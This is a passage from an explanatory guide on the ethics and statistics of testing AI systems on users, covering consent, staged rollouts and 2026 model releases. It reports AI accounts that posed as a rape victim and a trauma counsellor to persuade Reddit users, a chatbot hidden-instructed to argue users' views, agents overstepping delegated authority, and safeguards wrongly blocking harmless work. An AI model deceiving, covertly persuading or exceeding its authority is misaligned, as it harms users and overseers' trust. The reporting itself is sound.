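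Such accounts cover only faults that somebody eventually found. The shop could estimate how many go unnoticed by planting invented cases with known errors in its monitoring records, without sending anything to customers. If staff caught 45 of 50 within a day, the detection rate would be 90%, with a 95% interval of roughly 79% to 96%. The shop could also phone a random sample of customers a month after their cases closed and ask what had happened since. If those calls repeatedly revealed serious harm that the monitoring had missed, the monitoring would be inadequate even if it caught other faults quickly.

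The company should decide in advance how many people it would accept harming before it detects a fault, and that number has to depend on the kind of harm. The shop can repay a customer whose refund it wrongly refused, so it might tolerate a few dozen such errors if it finds them within a week. If the first sign of a fault may be a death, monitoring cannot detect it soon enough, and a company that foresees such a risk has to control it before release.

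## When testing on users needs their consent

A shop that decides how many customers it would accept harming makes that decision for people who don't know about it. In an A/B test, chance also determines which customers get the version the shop knows less about. The shop could give notice by telling customers that a test is taking place. It could also let anyone who objects opt out. Or it could ask for informed consent and include only people who agree after learning what the test involves. Informed consent gives customers the most control but places the greatest burden on the shop, so it is useful to know when notice or an opt-out is enough.

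### The A/B illusion

Michelle Meyer, who studies research ethics, thinks many objections to A/B tests rest on a mistake she calls the A/B illusion (Meyer, 2015, *Two Cheers for Corporate Experimentation*). People accept it when a company gives everyone version A, and would accept version B too, but they object when the company divides customers between the two to learn which is better. An article by Meyer and Christopher Chabris, quoted in Collins (2015), *Please experiment on us*, argues that companies "experiment" on people whenever they introduce a product without knowing its consequences.

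In one of Meyer's examples, the publisher Pearson gave different schools different versions of its teaching software. Two versions showed encouraging messages and the third showed none. The test drew public criticism, although apparently nobody had complained about the old software, which had no such messages. Students who saw no messages attempted more problems, so if Pearson had assumed that encouragement helps and shown the messages to everyone, it would have made the software worse.

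Some arithmetic supports Meyer. Suppose there is an even chance that a new version of the shop's assistant wrongly refuses one extra customer in 100. If the shop gives it to all 400,000 customers for a year, the expected number of extra refusals is 0.5 × 0.01 × 400,000 = 2,000. If the shop first tries it on 80,000 customers and drops it when the fault appears, the expected number is 400. But the test reduces expected refusals only in comparison with an untested release. If the shop would otherwise have kept the old version, the test adds 400 expected refusals, and the customers wrongly refused may not be the ones who benefit from what the shop learns.

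The opposing view is that nobody may use people to produce knowledge without their agreement, even when the risk is small. A company that gives everyone a new version is at least trying to serve them all, whereas in a test some people get a version mainly so that the company can learn from them. *Towards ethical good practice in cash transfer trials and their evaluation* describes another objection, that randomisation treats equal people unequally, for instance by giving money to only one of two equally poor households. This inequality matters little for the wording of a refund message, but more if one group gets something valuable that the company could afford to give everyone.

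### What people object to

In *Objecting to experiments that compare two unobjectionable policies or treatments* (2019), Meyer, Heck and colleagues tested the illusion in 16 studies with 5,873 participants. In the first, a hospital director wanted to reduce infections by reminding doctors of safety precautions. Some participants read that the director had printed the precautions on doctors' badges, others that the director had put them on posters, and others that the director had randomly assigned patients to one method or the other. On a scale from 1 (very inappropriate) to 5 (very appropriate), participants rated the badges 3.93, the posters 4.35 and the experiment 2.74. Healthcare workers reacted much like the general public.

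None of the descriptions mentioned consent. In the four studies where the researchers analysed participants' comments, 18% of those judging an experiment complained that nobody had asked or told the patients. Fewer than 1% of those judging a policy made this complaint, though patients had no more say in the policy than in the experiment.

Dietvorst, Mislavsky and Simonsohn (2019) replied in *Experimentation Aversion* that averaging alone can create this pattern. Suppose a host has one dessert with dairy and another with peanuts, and 30% of guests can't eat dairy while a different 30% can't eat peanuts. Each dessert is unacceptable to 30% of guests, but serving one or the other at random is unacceptable to 60%, even if nobody dislikes randomisation. It is fairer to compare the experiment with whichever of its two policies each person likes less. Meyer and colleagues had shown each participant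 only one option, so Dietvorst and colleagues estimated the rating of the less-liked policy by pairing answers from different participants. Across seven scenarios, the less-liked policy scored 3.44 and the experiment 3.48. The same three researchers had reported in *Critical Condition* that people accepted a corporate experiment whenever they accepted all its policies, even if it involved deception or lacked consent.

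Meyer's team then asked 1,955 people to rate both policies and the experiment. *Objecting to experiments even while approving of the policies or treatments* (Heck, Chabris and colleagues, 2020) reports that in four of five scenarios, participants rated the experiment below the policy they liked less. About 24% called the experiment inappropriate without objecting to either policy. This is good evidence that some people object to experiments as such. But opinion was divided, with 37% ranking the experiment best of the three options and 44% ranking it worst.

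The finding may also depend on how researchers describe the choice. Aarhus University's *Researchers dismantle research bomb* reports that the effect disappeared when two of the university's researchers changed the wording, expanded the setup and included more countries. But *No evidence that experiment aversion is not a robust empirical phenomenon* (Bas, Vosgerau and Ciulli, 2023) points out that the Aarhus researchers' direct replication succeeded. Those researchers' other studies changed too many details at once to show which ones mattered.

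These surveys measure what people think of imaginary decisions, and an unpopular test can still be right. Both camps usefully warn companies against testing any version they couldn't defend giving to everyone. Meyer's argument is strongest when both versions meet that standard.

### Facebook and its users' moods

In January 2012, Facebook altered the news feeds of 689,003 people for a week. It hid some of their friends' positive posts from one group, some negative posts from another, and random posts from comparison groups. *Experimental evidence of massive-scale emotional contagion through social networks* (Kramer, Guillory and Hancock, 2014) reported that people who saw fewer positive posts used about one fewer positive word per thousand in their own posts.

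Facebook told none of the users about the experiment. The researchers treated each user's acceptance of the general data policy as informed consent, although the policy gave no indication that Facebook might try to alter their mood. According to Swissinfo's *How a fake news study tested ethical research boundaries*, academics, lawyers and politicians criticised the company, which defended the study's importance but later admitted it had gone about the study the wrong way.

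Meyer's argument partly applies here. Facebook already chose which posts people saw, with unknown effects on their feelings, and ending the experiment wouldn't have ended that. But Facebook doesn't seem to have seriously considered releasing a feed that hid friends' good news, so the comparison with an untested release is weak. The small average effect also offers limited reassurance, because the researchers counted words and didn't check on anyone's health. If 5% of the users were depressed at the time, the experiment included more than 34,000 depressed people, and Facebook had no way to give them extra protection.

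### AI accounts on a debating forum

On the Reddit forum r/ChangeMyView, people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. From November 2024 to March 2025, researchers linked to the University of Zurich secretly posted AI-written comments in these debates. The Decoder reports 1,783 comments, but the archive that Reddit later allowed the forum's moderators to release contains 1,532.

A separate AI model read some users' old posts to guess their age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics, so that the replies could appeal to them personally. Jaidka and Ahmed (2026), in *How Far Did They Go?*, found that 43% of the released comments claimed a personal identity or experience. The accounts posed as a rape victim and a trauma counsellor, among others. In their instructions to the profiling model, quoted in 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who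 Conducted Secret AI Experiment*, the researchers falsely stated that the users had given informed consent.

Before the study, the university's ethics committee called it "exceptionally challenging". The committee advised the researchers to justify their approach better, inform participants as much as possible and follow the platform's rules, but its advice wasn't binding. The university later said that the lead researcher had left before the study began.

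The researchers told the moderators on 17 March 2025, after the experiment had ended, and the moderators told the forum on 26 April. Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) reproduces a statement in which the researchers argued that disclosure would have made the study unfeasible and that its importance to society justified breaking the forum's rules. They said they had checked every comment for harm. Reddit banned the accounts and threatened legal action. According to the moderators, the principal investigator received a formal warning. The researchers eventually apologised and decided not to publish their results.

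Reviewing individual comments couldn't prevent harm to the forum as a whole. Sara Gilbert of Cornell University asked whether people would still trust that they were debating with human beings, and whether the forum could serve its purpose without that trust. Losing it would harm everyone who uses the forum, including people who never received an AI reply. The A/B illusion is no defence here, since hardly anyone would accept a policy of filling the forum with invented rape survivors, even without randomisation.

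The moderators said they were happy to help researchers who asked first. They contrasted the study with OpenAI's work, which used a downloaded copy of the forum to measure persuasiveness without experimenting on its members. The researchers could have run an offline test like that, though it couldn't have measured how people respond in a live debate.

### Shorter plans for paying programmers

Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, has a plan mode in which it writes a plan for the user to approve before it changes any code. In March 2026, a paying user noticed that the plans had shrunk to brief lists. In *Anthropic, Do Not A/B Test My Workflow*, ramoz (2026) complained that Anthropic had changed an essential part of a professional tool without notice or an opt-out. When asked, Claude said that its instructions limited plans to 40 lines and forbade a context section.

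The engineer responsible for the test replied in a Hacker News discussion of ramoz's post that the instructions for plan mode had barely changed since much older models, and that newer models needed less direction. The engineer therefore suspected that shorter plans would let people work longer before reaching their usage limits, with similar results. Ramoz and a few thousand others had received the most extreme of several versions. The engineer had ended the test because early results showed little effect on usage limits.

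By then, another commenter had objected to the description of the test as "silent experimentation on users" and to the comparison with Meta, Facebook's owner, and ramoz had apologised and promised to revise the post. After the engineer's explanation, ramoz thanked them for the transparency and said a shorter plan would be fine if it explained what was about to happen and why.

Other users still disagreed. One asked whether the critics would prefer Anthropic to change things for everyone at once without testing, which is Meyer's argument. Another thought A/B tests were unethical unless companies told users and let them leave. A third, who relied on detailed instructions to keep Claude's behaviour predictable, said unexpected changes were mentally exhausting for days or even weeks, which the engineer couldn't have known from usage data.

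This case is much milder than the other two, because Anthropic had a plausible reason to think the shorter plans would help and nobody pretended to be someone else. But a bad plan can waste a programmer's afternoon, and someone who doesn't know about the test may lose more time looking for a fault in their own setup. Anthropic could have told users and offered a setting for the old plans without spoiling the test.

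Anthropic later handled another change to Claude Code in roughly this way. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, it gave a starting date for the new default, left users' pinned settings alone and kept the mode optional for large organisations while their administrators reviewed it. In between, a price test caused another row. Willison describes how a public pricing page suddenly restricted Claude Code to plans costing at least $100 a month, with no announcement that he could find. Anthropic's head of growth said the test affected about 2% of new customers, and the company changed course within hours.

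### What the law requires

The Common Rule, the main US rule on research with people, normally requires informed consent and review by an ethics board. It applies to research that a participating federal agency conducts or funds, and it defines research as a systematic investigation designed to contribute to generalisable knowledge. It usually doesn't cover an A/B test that a company runs to improve its own product, because the company funds the test itself. Often such a test also doesn't meet the definition of research, because it isn't designed to contribute to generalisable knowledge. A university may voluntarily apply similar standards to its staff, and separate rules cover trials of drugs and medical devices.

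Even when the Common Rule applies, an ethics board can waive consent if the research involves no more than minimal risk, could not practicably be done without the waiver and would not harm participants' rights or welfare. Where appropriate, researchers must also explain the study to participants afterwards. Meyer and colleagues note that hospitals often classify studies like the badge-and-poster example as quality improvement, which takes them outside the rules on research.

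Universities that partner with companies can also avoid having to get consent. *Behavioral nudges in social media ads show limited ability* reports an A/B test of vaccination advertisements in six countries on Meta's platform. The ethics board at the University of Texas at Austin approved the test without users' consent because Meta handled all the interactions with them and the researchers saw only totals. This arrangement protects users' privacy but doesn't help those who might object to being in the test.

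The EU has a specific consent rule for some AI systems. The AI Act generally leaves testing before release alone, as the text in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) sets out, but testing in real-world conditions is an exception. Article 60, as the EU adopted it in 2024, lets a provider test high-risk systems on people outside official test programmes (known as regulatory sandboxes) if it meets several conditions:

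- It submits a plan to the national authority and gets approval. If the authority doesn't reply within 30 days, that counts as approval unless national law says otherwise.
- It registers the test and limits it to six months, with one possible extension of six more.
- It protects participants who are vulnerable because of their age or disability.
- It makes sure that people can reverse or disregard the system's decisions.
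- It obtains informed consent.

Under Article 61, participants must receive clear information before the test about its purpose, its length, any inconvenience and how to have a decision reversed. They must also know that they can refuse, or leave at any time, without giving a reason or being disadvantaged. The provider must date and record their consent and give them a copy. Participants who leave can have their personal data deleted. In law enforcement, a provider may test without consent if asking for it would prevent the test. The test must not then affect participants negatively, and the provider must delete their data afterwards.

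The 2024 version of the testing rules covered only the sensitive uses on the Act's list, such as recruitment. The European Commission proposed adding AI in products that already have EU safety rules, such as medical devices. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules* reports that the EU published the amending law on 24 July 2026 and that it entered into force three days later. Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation extending real-world testing* says the wider testing rules began to apply on 2 August 2026.

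Even the wider rules don't cover most of the tests in this section. Article 60 concerns high-risk systems before release, so it doesn't apply to an A/B test of the shop's refund assistant or of plan mode. Once a high-risk system is on the market, the provider must monitor it but doesn't have to ask users to consent to each comparison. Data protection law still applies, and the Act bans some manipulative techniques. Beyond that, companies mostly have to set their own standard.

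### Notice, an opt-out or prior consent

The cases suggest six things to check before a test begins.

The first is how badly the test could harm the worst-affected person, and whether the company could undo that harm. Anthropic could restore the longer plans in minutes, but it couldn't give users back the afternoons they had lost, and Facebook couldn't undo a user's bad week.

A company also has to consider how far the test departs from the service people think they are getting. Users of a news feed expect the company to choose which posts they see, but not to use that choice to alter their mood. People who pay for a professional tool have a stronger claim to a stable service than visitors to a free website.

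Vulnerable users need separate attention because a change that is harmless for most people may be serious for them. If the company can't identify them, it should assume that some are in the test.

Deception usually calls for prior consent, because people can't protect their own interests when misled about what is happening. Falsely telling someone that a survivor of sexual assault is replying to them is much more serious than a trivial omission, such as not telling a customer which of two button colours they have.

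Tests can affect people who never use the product, such as the other members of the Zurich forum. A user can't consent for them, so the company has to remove the risk to them or get their consent too.

People need a real way to decline a test. An employee whose manager chose the software, or a patient with only one clinic nearby, can't easily go elsewhere, so they should be able to keep the old version without a penalty.

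Notice is enough when the possible harm is slight and reversible, both versions are fit for general release and nobody is deceived about anything important. If the test changes something people rely on but the harm would be modest and easy to undo, the company should also offer an opt-out. It should get prior consent if the harm could be serious or lasting, vulnerable people are likely to be affected, or the test involves substantial deception. By this standard, the plan mode test needed notice and an opt-out, and the Facebook study needed prior consent. The Zurich study needed the agreement of the forum and of the people it replied to, and its use of invented survivors would have been hard to justify even with that agreement.

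| Proposed test | Main risk | What the company should offer |
|---|---|---|
| The shop's replies begin with an apology instead of a thank-you | Slight annoyance | A standing notice that the shop tests its wording |
| A companion app tries a more affectionate personality | Dependence, or distress when a familiar companion changes | Prior consent and an easy way back |
| A shopping agent starts buying without asking each time | Lost money and unwanted contracts | Prior consent, a spending limit and a way to cancel |

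A small difference in wording can still matter. If one version of the shop's message discourages customers from claiming a refund the law guarantees, the shop shouldn't use it on anyone, even with their consent.

A general notice isn't enough for the companion app, because its likely users clearly include lonely people, and the new personality may encourage the attachment that puts them at risk. The app could invite adults to try the new personality for two weeks, keep the old one available and tell them how to get help. It shouldn't punish people who decline by making their existing companion seem hurt.

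If the company needs consent to try the personality on 1,000 people, Meyer's argument implies that it also needs consent to change everyone's companion without a test. People who decline the test should have a choice about the eventual release too.

With the shopping agent, the account holder might agree to a spending limit of $50 a week and choose which shops the agent can use. That consent doesn't cover someone who shares the bank account, or a small seller who receives 40 mistaken orders and has to pay for the returns. The company should therefore limit the number of orders and reimburse sellers for their losses. A test in which the agent asks for confirmation more often would need only notice and an opt-out.

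### What consent costs

The shop's earlier A/B test needed 160,000 customers. If 20% of those asked agree to take part, the shop has to ask 800,000, or two years' worth of customers. If it instead includes customers by default and 5% opt out, it needs about 168,000. Requiring prior consent would make many small tests impossible, which is a good reason to require it only for larger risks.

Volunteers may also differ from everyone else. Meyer and colleagues suggest that people who dislike experiments will tend to stay away or drop out. Suppose a new assistant saves confident customers five minutes but delays anxious ones by five. If 30% of all customers are anxious, the average saving is 0.7 × 5 − 0.3 × 5 = 2 minutes. If only 10% of volunteers are anxious, the average saving in the test will be 4 minutes. The shop can correct this by giving anxious volunteers more weight, but only if it knows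 which volunteers are anxious and they resemble the anxious customers who refused.

People who know about a test may behave differently, too. A test can measure this by giving some participants the notice without the change. *Conceptualizing Experimental Controls Using the Potential Outcomes Framework* describes an experiment on whether the threat of fact-checking makes US state legislators more truthful. Some received a warning letter, some received a neutral letter saying only that researchers were studying their accuracy, and some received nothing. The difference between the last two groups shows the effect of knowing about the study. A company could do the same for a minor change, as long as it left the unnotified group on the existing version and used only records it already kept.

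Users don't need to know every detail of a test to consent to it. A reader commenting on Retraction Watch's article applies the philosopher Sissela Bok's idea that people can agree to a type of secret without knowing its content. *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026) took a similar approach. Its participants knew they were talking to an AI and agreed to a study in which some information might be inaccurate. Those the AI had encouraged to believe a conspiracy theory received corrections before leaving.

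In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tried this for much longer. They recruited 3,160 people to use a chatbot. For eight weeks, one group's chatbot followed hidden instructions to argue against their views on universal basic income whenever the subject fitted the conversation. Participants knew they were in a study and might encounter persuasive information, but they did not know about these instructions. That group's views shifted by 0.034 standard deviations, about a tenth of the effect of a single openly persuasive conversation. Researchers can therefore study some hidden persuasion over months without secretly recruiting anyone.

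The study also shows how consent can distort results. Velez and colleagues paid people to hold at least ten conversations a week, and added economic news and suggested topics because too few users were encountering the arguments. These measures probably created more opportunities for persuasion than ordinary use would, while knowing about the study may have made participants more resistant. It is unknown how far these two errors cancel out. The participants also knew they were talking to an AI, so the experiment can't show how people respond to AI accounts that pose as humans.

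### What would narrow the disagreement

Most of the evidence on the A/B illusion comes from imaginary cases, but companies could ask real users. After a low-risk test, the shop could tell 500 randomly chosen participants what it did and ask whether they would have agreed. If 475 said yes, the share would be 95%, with an interval of about 93% to 97%. The shop could ask the same question of customers who received a similar change without a test. If they objected just as often, the change itself would be the problem. Approval after the event isn't consent, and people may be more forgiving once they know that nothing went wrong, so the shop should use the answers to plan its next test, not to justify the one it already ran.

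A company can also measure how asking for consent affects a test's results. For a harmless change, it could run the test once with volunteers and once with everyone who hadn't opted out, then compare the results. If they usually agreed, companies would have less reason to avoid asking. If they often differed, the case for opt-outs in low-risk tests would be stronger. A public register of finished tests, including the ones that annoyed people, would let outsiders check whether companies were calling risky tests minor.

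Someone who believes it is always wrong to use people without their agreement won't accept a 95% approval rate as justification, because the other 5% were also in the test. For small changes, a clear notice and a working opt-out would let most of that 5% leave, with little effect on the result.

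## How to widen access in stages

Even when customers have clear notice and a working opt-out, the shop has to decide how many of them get a new version at once. Staged exposure lets it raise that number step by step.

Suppose the shop wants its assistant to answer customers directly and pay refunds of up to $40 without an employee's approval. Employees would still decide on larger refunds, and only they could refuse one. The plan might look like this:

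| Stage | Question | Who takes part, and for how long | What the shop tells them | What stops it | Who decides to continue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offline test | Is the new version good enough to try? | No live users, a few days | Nothing | A score below the threshold, or any severe error | Head of engineering |
| Staff use | Does it work with the real software? | 40 employees with invented orders, two weeks | Its known faults and how to report new ones | A payment to the wrong person, or a fault nobody can explain | Head of customer service |
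| Informed volunteers | Do customers understand it? | 300 customers who agree, three weeks | Everything they need to give informed consent | Serious harm, or repeated confusion | Head of customer service |
| Small random share | Does it work for ordinary customers? | 5% of customers, about 1,000 in 18 days | A notice with an opt-out | Serious harm, or too many wrong refunds | A manager with no stake in the launch date |
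| Larger random share | Do rarer faults appear, and can staff keep up? | 50% of customers, about 30,000 in eight weeks | The same notice | The same faults, or a growing backlog | The same manager |
| Everyone | Does it stay good? | All customers, with no end date | A standing notice and a way to reach a person | A monitoring alert | The same manager, after any stop |

Anyone on duty can stop a stage, but only the named person can start the next one. After each random stage, the shop waits another week before deciding, to give any second complaints time to arrive.

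The whole sequence takes about four months, so the shop should use it only for changes that give the assistant new powers. A reworded greeting could go straight from the offline test to the 5% stage.

### A notice customers can understand

The random stages need notice and an opt-out because the likely harm is modest and the shop can usually repair it. Customers might see this before the assistant's first reply:

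> Until 20 March, we are testing a computer program that answers some refund requests, including yours. It can pay refunds of up to $40. Our staff decide on larger refunds, and only they can refuse a refund of any size. The program can make mistakes, such as getting the amount wrong. You can type "person" at any time and a member of staff will take over. If you don't want to take part, you can choose "Staff only", which won't affect your right to a refund. Our staff will read these conversations to check for mistakes, and we will delete the conversations after 90 days.

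The notice describes a likely mistake because customers can't base a decision on a promise to "improve your experience". During the volunteer stage, the shop can ask people to explain the notice in their own words, then rewrite any part they misunderstand.

### The arithmetic of rare harms

If a harm strikes each user with probability p, the chance that a stage of n users shows at least one case is

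1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If a harm affects one user in 10,000, a stage of 1,000 users has about a 9.5% chance (1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰) of showing at least one case. With 30,000 users, the chance rises to 95%.

The same formula gives a limit on the harm rate after a clean stage. The highest rate still compatible with seeing no cases, at 95% confidence, is the one that would produce a clean stage only 5% of the time:

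(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so

p ≈ 3 / n

If a stage produces no failures, the rule of three puts the upper 95% confidence limit on the failure rate at about three divided by the number of users. That limit is 0.3% for 1,000 users and one in 10,000 for 30,000 users. The same rule gives the earlier limit of 0.6% for 500 offline tasks without a failure.

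The expected number of people harmed is n × p, which is three under the rule. A company that wants a 95% chance of discovering a harm through its users should therefore expect to harm three of them, however rare the harm is. If staff notice only half the cases, the stage needs 60,000 users and the expected number harmed rises to six.

The formula also assumes that the stage resembles later use. Thirty thousand customers in March won't reveal a fault that affects only Christmas gifts.

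### Harms that users should never have to reveal

Three wrong $40 refunds may be acceptable if they expose a fault, but no company should wait for users to discover a grave or permanent harm that it can foresee. Examples include a system encouraging a suicide, telling someone with a heart attack to stay at home, or giving a violent man his former partner's address. The same applies to help with weapons, whose victims may never have used the product.

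Large services can't rely on small stages to reveal rare harms. If a harm affects one user in a million each week, a week-long stage of 30,000 users has about a 3% chance of including a case. In a service with 500 million weekly users, the same harm would affect about 500 people a week.

Offline tests can find a rare failure in far fewer conversations than a live trial if the shop knows which conversations are risky. Suppose one customer in 1,000 mentions a violent partner, and the assistant reveals an address in one in ten of those conversations. The failure then affects one customer in 10,000, so the shop would need about 30,000 random customers to have a 95% chance of seeing it. Thirty simulated conversations about violent partners would give about the same chance and harm nobody. This works only if the simulations resemble the real conversations and someone thinks to include them. The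 shop can also remove the danger by denying the assistant access to addresses.

### Staff, volunteers and random users

Employees can describe a fault precisely, and the shop can watch their sessions closely. But employees already know the returns policy and may not want to criticise a colleague's product. They may also use a system much more heavily than customers do. IT Brief UK reports that during internal testing of GPT-5.6, the average OpenAI researcher's daily output from the model was more than double the highest level seen with GPT-5.5. Such heavy use helps expose faults in long tasks but shows little about a beginner's first hour.

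Volunteers bring real problems and have agreed to the risk, but they tend to be more confident and forgiving than other customers. Randomly chosen users best represent the shop's existing customers, particularly if few opt out, and the shop can compare them with customers who still have the old version. However, 1,000 users are far too few for the A/B test of complaint rates described earlier.

These differences affect how many people a stage needs. Suppose 2% of customers write poor English, and the assistant misreads one in 100 of their messages. The overall rate is one in 5,000, so by the rule of three the shop needs 15,000 random customers. If these customers make up 0.5% of volunteers, it needs 60,000 volunteers. Employees who write fluent English will never reveal the fault. If the shop instead recruits volunteers who write poor English, it needs only 300.

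### Looking often without crying wolf

The shop will want to check a stage every day so that it can stop early. But the observed rate moves up and down by chance as cases come in, so even if the true rate is acceptable, each check is another chance for it to look unacceptable. Checking the A/B test early raised its false-alarm rate for the same reason.

A sequential stopping rule allows for this in advance. One of the simplest is a one-sided form of the sequential probability ratio test, which the statistician Abraham Wald developed in the 1940s. Suppose the shop can accept wrong refunds in 1% of cases and considers 3% unacceptable. Someone checks every case and keeps a running score that starts at 1:

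- For a wrong refund, multiply the score by 0.03 / 0.01 = 3.
- For a correct one, multiply it by 0.97 / 0.99 ≈ 0.98.
- Stop the stage if the score reaches 20.

If the true rate is 1%, the average multiplier is 0.01 × 3 + 0.99 × (0.97 / 0.99) = 1. The score then behaves like the money of a gambler who starts with $1 in a fair game and can't go into debt. The gambler has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching $20, because a higher chance would bring their average holdings above the $1 they started with. The false-alarm rate therefore stays at or below 5% even if the shop checks the score after every case, and it is lower if the true rate is below 1%.

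In practice, the shop can work out the stopping points beforehand:

| Wrong refunds so far | Stop if they all fall within the first |
|---|---|
| 3 | 17 cases |
| 4 | 72 cases |
| 5 | 127 cases |
| 6 | 182 cases |

If the true rate is 3%, the rule stops the stage after 230 to 310 cases on average. The shop must choose both rates before the stage begins, and it shouldn't expand early just because the first 100 cases raised no alarm. One severe error, such as paying the wrong person, is enough to stop the stage, so the shop doesn't need such a rule for severe errors.

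### Widening an agent's permissions

An agent's exposure depends on both the number of users and the amount it can spend on each order. With a $40 limit, the assistant could lose at most $40,000 in a stage of 1,000 customers with one order each. Raising the limit to $400 would increase the possible loss to $400,000, the same as admitting 10,000 customers at the $40 limit. The limit should apply to the whole order, since an assistant could otherwise make ten payments of $40 on one order. The shop should also cap the total for each day.

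An agent can start by reading records, then draft actions, then act with approval, and finally act alone within limits. The shop should widen either the permissions or the audience at each step. If it widens both at once and wrong refunds rise, it won't know which change to reverse. A new permission should also start with a small group, even if many people already use the agent for other things.

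How long an agent may work unsupervised is also a permission. In September 2026, OpenAI launched dots, agents that keep working in the background and can use a person's email and other accounts. OpenAI tested whether they stayed within their authority over a series of tasks. With five tasks between the first and the last, 8.6% of runs included a moderate overstep, such as carrying information between unrelated tasks. The share rose to 19.7% when there were ten tasks in between. None of these oversteps was severe, but the result is a good reason to begin with short assignments.

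The agents also have to detect when a permission is reduced. In another test, they responded correctly in all 17 cases where a permission explicitly changed partway through a task. This is encouraging, but so small a sample is still compatible with a failure rate of up to 16%.

OpenAI has been widening some permissions gradually. In late 2026, it began letting dots pay for purchases with a substitute card number, which hides the real one from the agent and the seller. It started with adult subscribers to its Pro plan in the United States. These limits reduce the number of people at risk, but subscribers to an expensive plan aren't a random sample of users, so their results may not predict how less experienced users will manage.

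### GPT-2 in 2019

OpenAI released its language model GPT-2 in stages, making a more capable version available each time rather than admitting more users. According to MIT Technology Review, OpenAI published a version 8% of the full size in February 2019 and later one about a quarter of the full size. It then released a half-size version, followed by the full model. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), OpenAI's report on the process, explains that the time between releases allowed for study of the risks and benefits as the models grew.

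Outside researchers studied bias in GPT-2 and whether software could detect its writing. When OpenAI released the half-size version, it said their findings, or malicious use of that version, could change its plan to publish the full model. Cornell University researchers asked people to rate how credible the text from each version was. The quarter-size version scored 6.07 out of 10, the half-size version 6.72 and the full version 6.91. OpenAI said the small final increase made it more inclined to publish the full model, although its partners had found that people could adapt GPT-2 for misuse.

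This was a real check between stages, but it covered only one of the risks, credibility. And while OpenAI could have withheld the next size, it couldn't take back copies that people had already downloaded.

### Gradual releases in 2026

In April 2026, Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws, to about 50 organisations that maintain important software. *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that these organisations found more than 10,000 serious flaws in about a month. Anthropic also used the model to search public software projects, and people checked 1,752 of the flaws it had rated serious. About 91% were real, and 62% were serious.

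The stage also revealed that people couldn't repair flaws as fast as the model found them, which a test of the model alone wouldn't have shown. The projects' maintainers had fixed only 75 of the roughly 530 serious flaws that Anthropic had reported to them, partly because many reports were recent. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down.

On 2 June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced that about 150 more organisations would get access to Mythos Preview once they met Anthropic's security requirements. It also said Anthropic had not yet developed safeguards strong enough for a general release. A week later, Anthropic judged its safeguards ready and released Fable 5, a model of the same class, to the public. The new organisations could have added little evidence in that week, and they had joined to use Mythos Preview, not to test Fable 5's safeguards. The evidence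 for those safeguards came largely from deliberate attacks on them, including more than 1,000 hours of work by outside testers.

When Fable 5's safeguards detected a request about subjects such as cybersecurity or biology, an older model answered instead and Anthropic told the user. This happened in under 5% of sessions. On 12 June, the US government restricted access by foreign nationals after learning that researchers at Amazon had found a way around some of the safeguards. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company couldn't reliably check nationality in real time, so it suspended the model for everyone. It restored access on 1 July with a new safeguard that interrupted harmless coding work more often.

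Later versions reduced the interruptions. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reports that Fable 5.1, released in September, would intervene 85% less often on medical and biology questions. That is progress only if the safeguards still stop dangerous requests, which the figure doesn't measure. According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, the version with fewer safeguards is still available only to vetted organisations, although it is the same underlying model as the public Fable 5.2.

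OpenAI first released GPT-5.6 on 26 June to a small group of trusted partners, at the US government's request. The partners used the model through the API and the coding tool Codex. In *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), OpenAI warned that safeguards might block or delay legitimate work and said it would use the preview to test whether people could still do their normal jobs.

A gradual worldwide release followed, as Techzine's *GPT-5.6 now widely available* reported. Around the same time, OpenAI introduced an agent called ChatGPT Work, starting with some of its paid plans. The Decoder's *OpenAI admits it "didn't get everything quite right" with ChatGPT Work launch* describes complaints about a confusing new desktop app, usage limits that users reached quickly and worse results when several agents worked together. Because each stage tests only the product its participants use, a preview through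 the API and Codex was unlikely to reveal faults in a redesigned ChatGPT app.

OpenAI introduced GPT-6 Astra in stages even among its own staff. The model had to pass alignment tests before anyone could use it internally, and OpenAI then restricted staff use for a period before widening it. OpenAI says this experience shaped the safeguards for the public release, including a monitor for unauthorised actions based on its internal one. In *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI warned users that the monitor might wrongly pause or stop their work, and limited advanced cybersecurity work to a small group of testers at first. The release began with businesses to give them time to fix weaknesses in their software, according to Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026).

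### What rollback can't undo

Staged exposure is much safer when the company can quickly return users to the previous version. The shop should keep the old version running, practise switching back to it before the first customer arrives, and record who has which version. The records matter because a company can't withdraw a system from one group if it can't tell who belongs to it, as Anthropic's suspension of Fable 5 shows.

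Rollback only affects future actions. Emails already sent stay in people's inboxes, a payment to the wrong account may be impossible to recover, and a customer who believed a false statement about a guarantee may have thrown the product away. The shop has to use its case numbers to find the people affected, tell them what went wrong and compensate them where it can.

A delay makes some actions reversible. At the 50% stage, the assistant handles about 550 cases a day. If the shop holds every payment for 24 hours and discovers a fault after three days, it can still cancel the wrong payments among the latest 550 cases, but not those among the 1,100 before them. The hold also makes every customer wait a day longer for their money. The shop could hold only unusual payments, but wrong payments that look ordinary would then go out immediately.

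Emotional attachment is harder to undo, because rollback can itself cause harm. Someone who has grown close to a companion app's new personality may experience its removal as a loss, even if the company had good reasons. The company can explain the change in advance and offer support, but it can't restore the person's earlier feelings. It should therefore limit both how many people use such a personality in early stages and how long they use it.

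A version repaired after a rollback may contain new faults. In Presence, OpenAI's customer-support product, a coding agent proposes updates to address gaps found in live conversations, and OpenAI says teams can test and approve these updates. The shop would have to decide how much of its earlier evidence still applies to each update. If the repair changes how the assistant calculates refunds, the 30,000 customers who used the old version no longer count towards the rule of three for wrong amounts, and the new version should start again with a small group.

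## How to combine the three kinds of evidence

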